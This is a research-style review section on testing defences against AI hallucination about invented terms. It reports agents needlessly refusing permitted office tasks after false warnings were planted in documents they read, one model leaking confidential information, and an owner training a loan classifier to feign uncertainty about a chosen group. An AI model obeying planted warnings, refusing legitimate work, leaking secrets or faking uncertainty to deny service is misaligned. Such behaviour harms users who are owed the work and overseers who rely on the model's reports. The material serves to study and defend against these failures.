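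However, recent words are not completely unknown, because models may work out some meanings from the words' parts and some words may be older than their recorded dates. An example sentence raised the share of later words that the models defined correctly to 31.2%, so the main comparison should leave out example sentences. Recent words can also be used to test whether a model wrongly denies that something real exists, which inventions cannot. In a good reply, the model would say that it does not recognise the word and that the word may be new.

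#### Unseen methods and enough items

A defence may learn to detect words invented by one method rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. If developers tune it on recombined medical terms, they should test it on inventions made by other methods, such as pseudowords built from letter sequences, altered names and names generated by another model. The attacker in the test should also know how the defence works and be able to adapt to it.

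Finding no effect means little unless the test could have detected one. *Pseudowords as probes* used fastText, the letter-based program, as a positive control. Its choices agreed with people's more often when the difference between the two options was larger, so the items contained a signal the language models could have used. In a test of fluency, people could serve as the control. If they accept smooth inventions no more often than clumsy ones, the two sets are probably too similar.

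The test must also be large. Each experiment in *Pseudowords as probes* had only 50 items. By a standard calculation, a test needs about 1,100 inventions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hallucination rate from 20% to 25%, and about 300 in each group for a rise from 20% to 30%.

#### What would count against the fluency hypothesis

Equal hallucination rates for smooth and clumsy inventions, in a large test with their other properties matched, would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. For this result to count, the models would have to abstain some of the time, and people would have to show the expected difference on the same items. A higher rate for clumsy inventions would be even stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

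Other results would favour different explanations. If a model treated smooth invented terms as real only when they resembled real ones, the resemblance would be the more likely cause. If naturalness made no difference, but the model explained more invented terms when the question presupposed they were real, the question would matter more than the name. If the model explained smooth inventions more often without a rise in its internal familiarity signal, they might simply be easier to define.

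### What a stricter gate costs

The simplest defence is to raise the threshold for answering, but the model then also declines more questions about real terms. The models that were best at abstaining on PhantomBench were also more cautious about common real concepts. A test should therefore measure how selective a model is by comparing its abstention rates on invented and real terms, which would ideally be 100% for invented terms and zero for real terms it knows.

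The table shows this trade-off with hypothetical figures. In this example, familiarity scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0 for inventions, 1 for obscure terms the model can explain and 2 for well-known terms. The model answers when a term's score is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Inventions explained | Well-known terms refused | Obscure terms refused | Chance that at least one of 20 inventions passes |
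|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 31% | Over 99% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 50% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 69% | 75% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 50% | 84% | 37% |

At the strictest threshold, the model refuses to explain half of the well-known terms, yet an attacker with 20 tries still succeeds more than a third of the time. It refuses obscure terms most often, and these may be the ones people most need explained.

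The trade-off also depends on how often people ask about invented terms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 questions are about invented terms and the rest are about well-known ones. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 would prevent about two false explanations and cause about 240 more needless refusals. That might be worth it for questions about drug doses but not for general questions. If the assistant looks up low-scoring terms instead of refusing, the main drawbacks are the added time and expense.

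A better signal helps more than a stricter threshold. If the average score for well-known terms were 3 instead of 2, a threshold of 1.5 would still let through 7% of invented terms, but the model would refuse 7% of well-known terms instead of 31%.

A model's general accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring both errors. *AbstentionBench* found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. On questions too recent for a model's training data, higher accuracy was even associated with worse abstention.

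### Attacks that make a model refuse

Attackers can also exploit a cautious gate by trying to make a model refuse something it could safely do. Xiao (2026) tested this in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, using AI agents that complete office tasks with software tools. Xiao placed a false warning in material the agent would read, such as a document from an unverified source. The official records still showed that the task was allowed, so the agent should have completed it.

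The main test used 51 tasks, each run with and without the false warning. Needless abstention is the share of tasks that an agent completed without the warning but not with it. Xiao also tried instructing agents to put caution first.

| Needless abstention | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 21.6% | 27.5% | 9.8% |
| Told to put caution first | 64.7% | 41.2% | 86.3% |

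Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate under ordinary instructions and the highest when told to be cautious. It completed 96% of the tasks that contained no false warnings under both instructions, so a test without an attacker would have missed the problem. GPT-5.4's figures are harder to interpret because its success on those tasks fell from 88% to 71% under the cautious instruction.

The wording of a warning may matter as well as the evidence for it. In seven document tasks, Xiao described the same legal restriction either as an explicit warning or as plain facts. This time the restriction was real within the task, so the agent should have stopped in both cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped every time after the explicit warning and never after the factual description. But it showed no difference in seven publishing tasks, so the effect may depend on the type of task.

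#### Checking a warning before obeying it

Xiao's proposed defence labels each source by how trustworthy it is and tells the agent to check warnings from weak sources against official records or the content itself. With this check, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash completed all 15 document tasks that contained false warnings, compared with 27% and 13% under the cautious instruction. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 33% to 73%. Forging the trust label on the false warning made little difference in these tests, because agents could still check the records. When Xiao changed the records too, the agents abstained in 93–100% of cases, which was then correct.

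The check worked less well in 16 publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4's completion rate rose only from 31% to 38%. In seven other publishing tasks, where the agent should have withheld confidential information, GPT-5.4 leaked it three times with the check and twice under ordinary instructions, although the other two models leaked less often with the check. Xiao supplied the trust labels, so the experiment does not show how a real system would determine which sources to trust.

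The results suggest that a general instruction to be cautious is a risky defence against invented terms, although none of these tasks involved such terms. The instruction might reduce false explanations but also make it easier for an attacker to get the model to refuse legitimate work. A test of a defence should therefore also include real terms paired with a false claim that they do not exist.

#### When the owner creates the uncertainty

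The attacker can also be the organisation that runs the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an organisation can make its model falsely uncertain about a chosen group of people. A lender could then avoid serving that group by citing the model's uncertainty.

They demonstrated this on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Their method trains the model towards these probabilities for the chosen group:

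correct answer: ε + (1 − ε)/C

each other answer: (1 − ε)/C

Here C is the number of possible answers, and ε controls how far the correct one stays ahead. In one experiment, a model predicted whether people would repay a loan, so C was 2. With ε set to 0.2, the target was 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.4 for the other. The chosen group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model was still right about 94% of the time for this group, but its confidence fell towards 60%. If the lender required 70% confidence, the model would abstain on most of these applicants. Its overall accuracy barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would miss the manipulation.

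The researchers' audit compares confidence with accuracy on a set of reference cases. In the loan experiment, the overall average gap between the two rose only from about 1 to 3 percentage points, but it was 11 points in the confidence range the manipulation targeted. A cryptographic proof lets the auditor confirm that the scores come from the model in use without seeing how the model works.

The audit can miss the manipulation if the reference cases include too few people from the affected group. A gap can also arise by accident, so it warrants further investigation but does not prove bad intent. The proof took less than a second per case for the loan model but more than five minutes per image for one larger image classifier, so it would probably be impractical for a large language model.

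A simpler check would be to collect the questions a language model declines and ask them again, telling it to give its best answer. If it gets most of them right, ignorance does not explain the refusals. The check would not identify the cause, which could be a deliberate change to the model, a planted warning or a threshold that is too strict. It could also fail if the owner had trained the model to give wrong answers when pressed.
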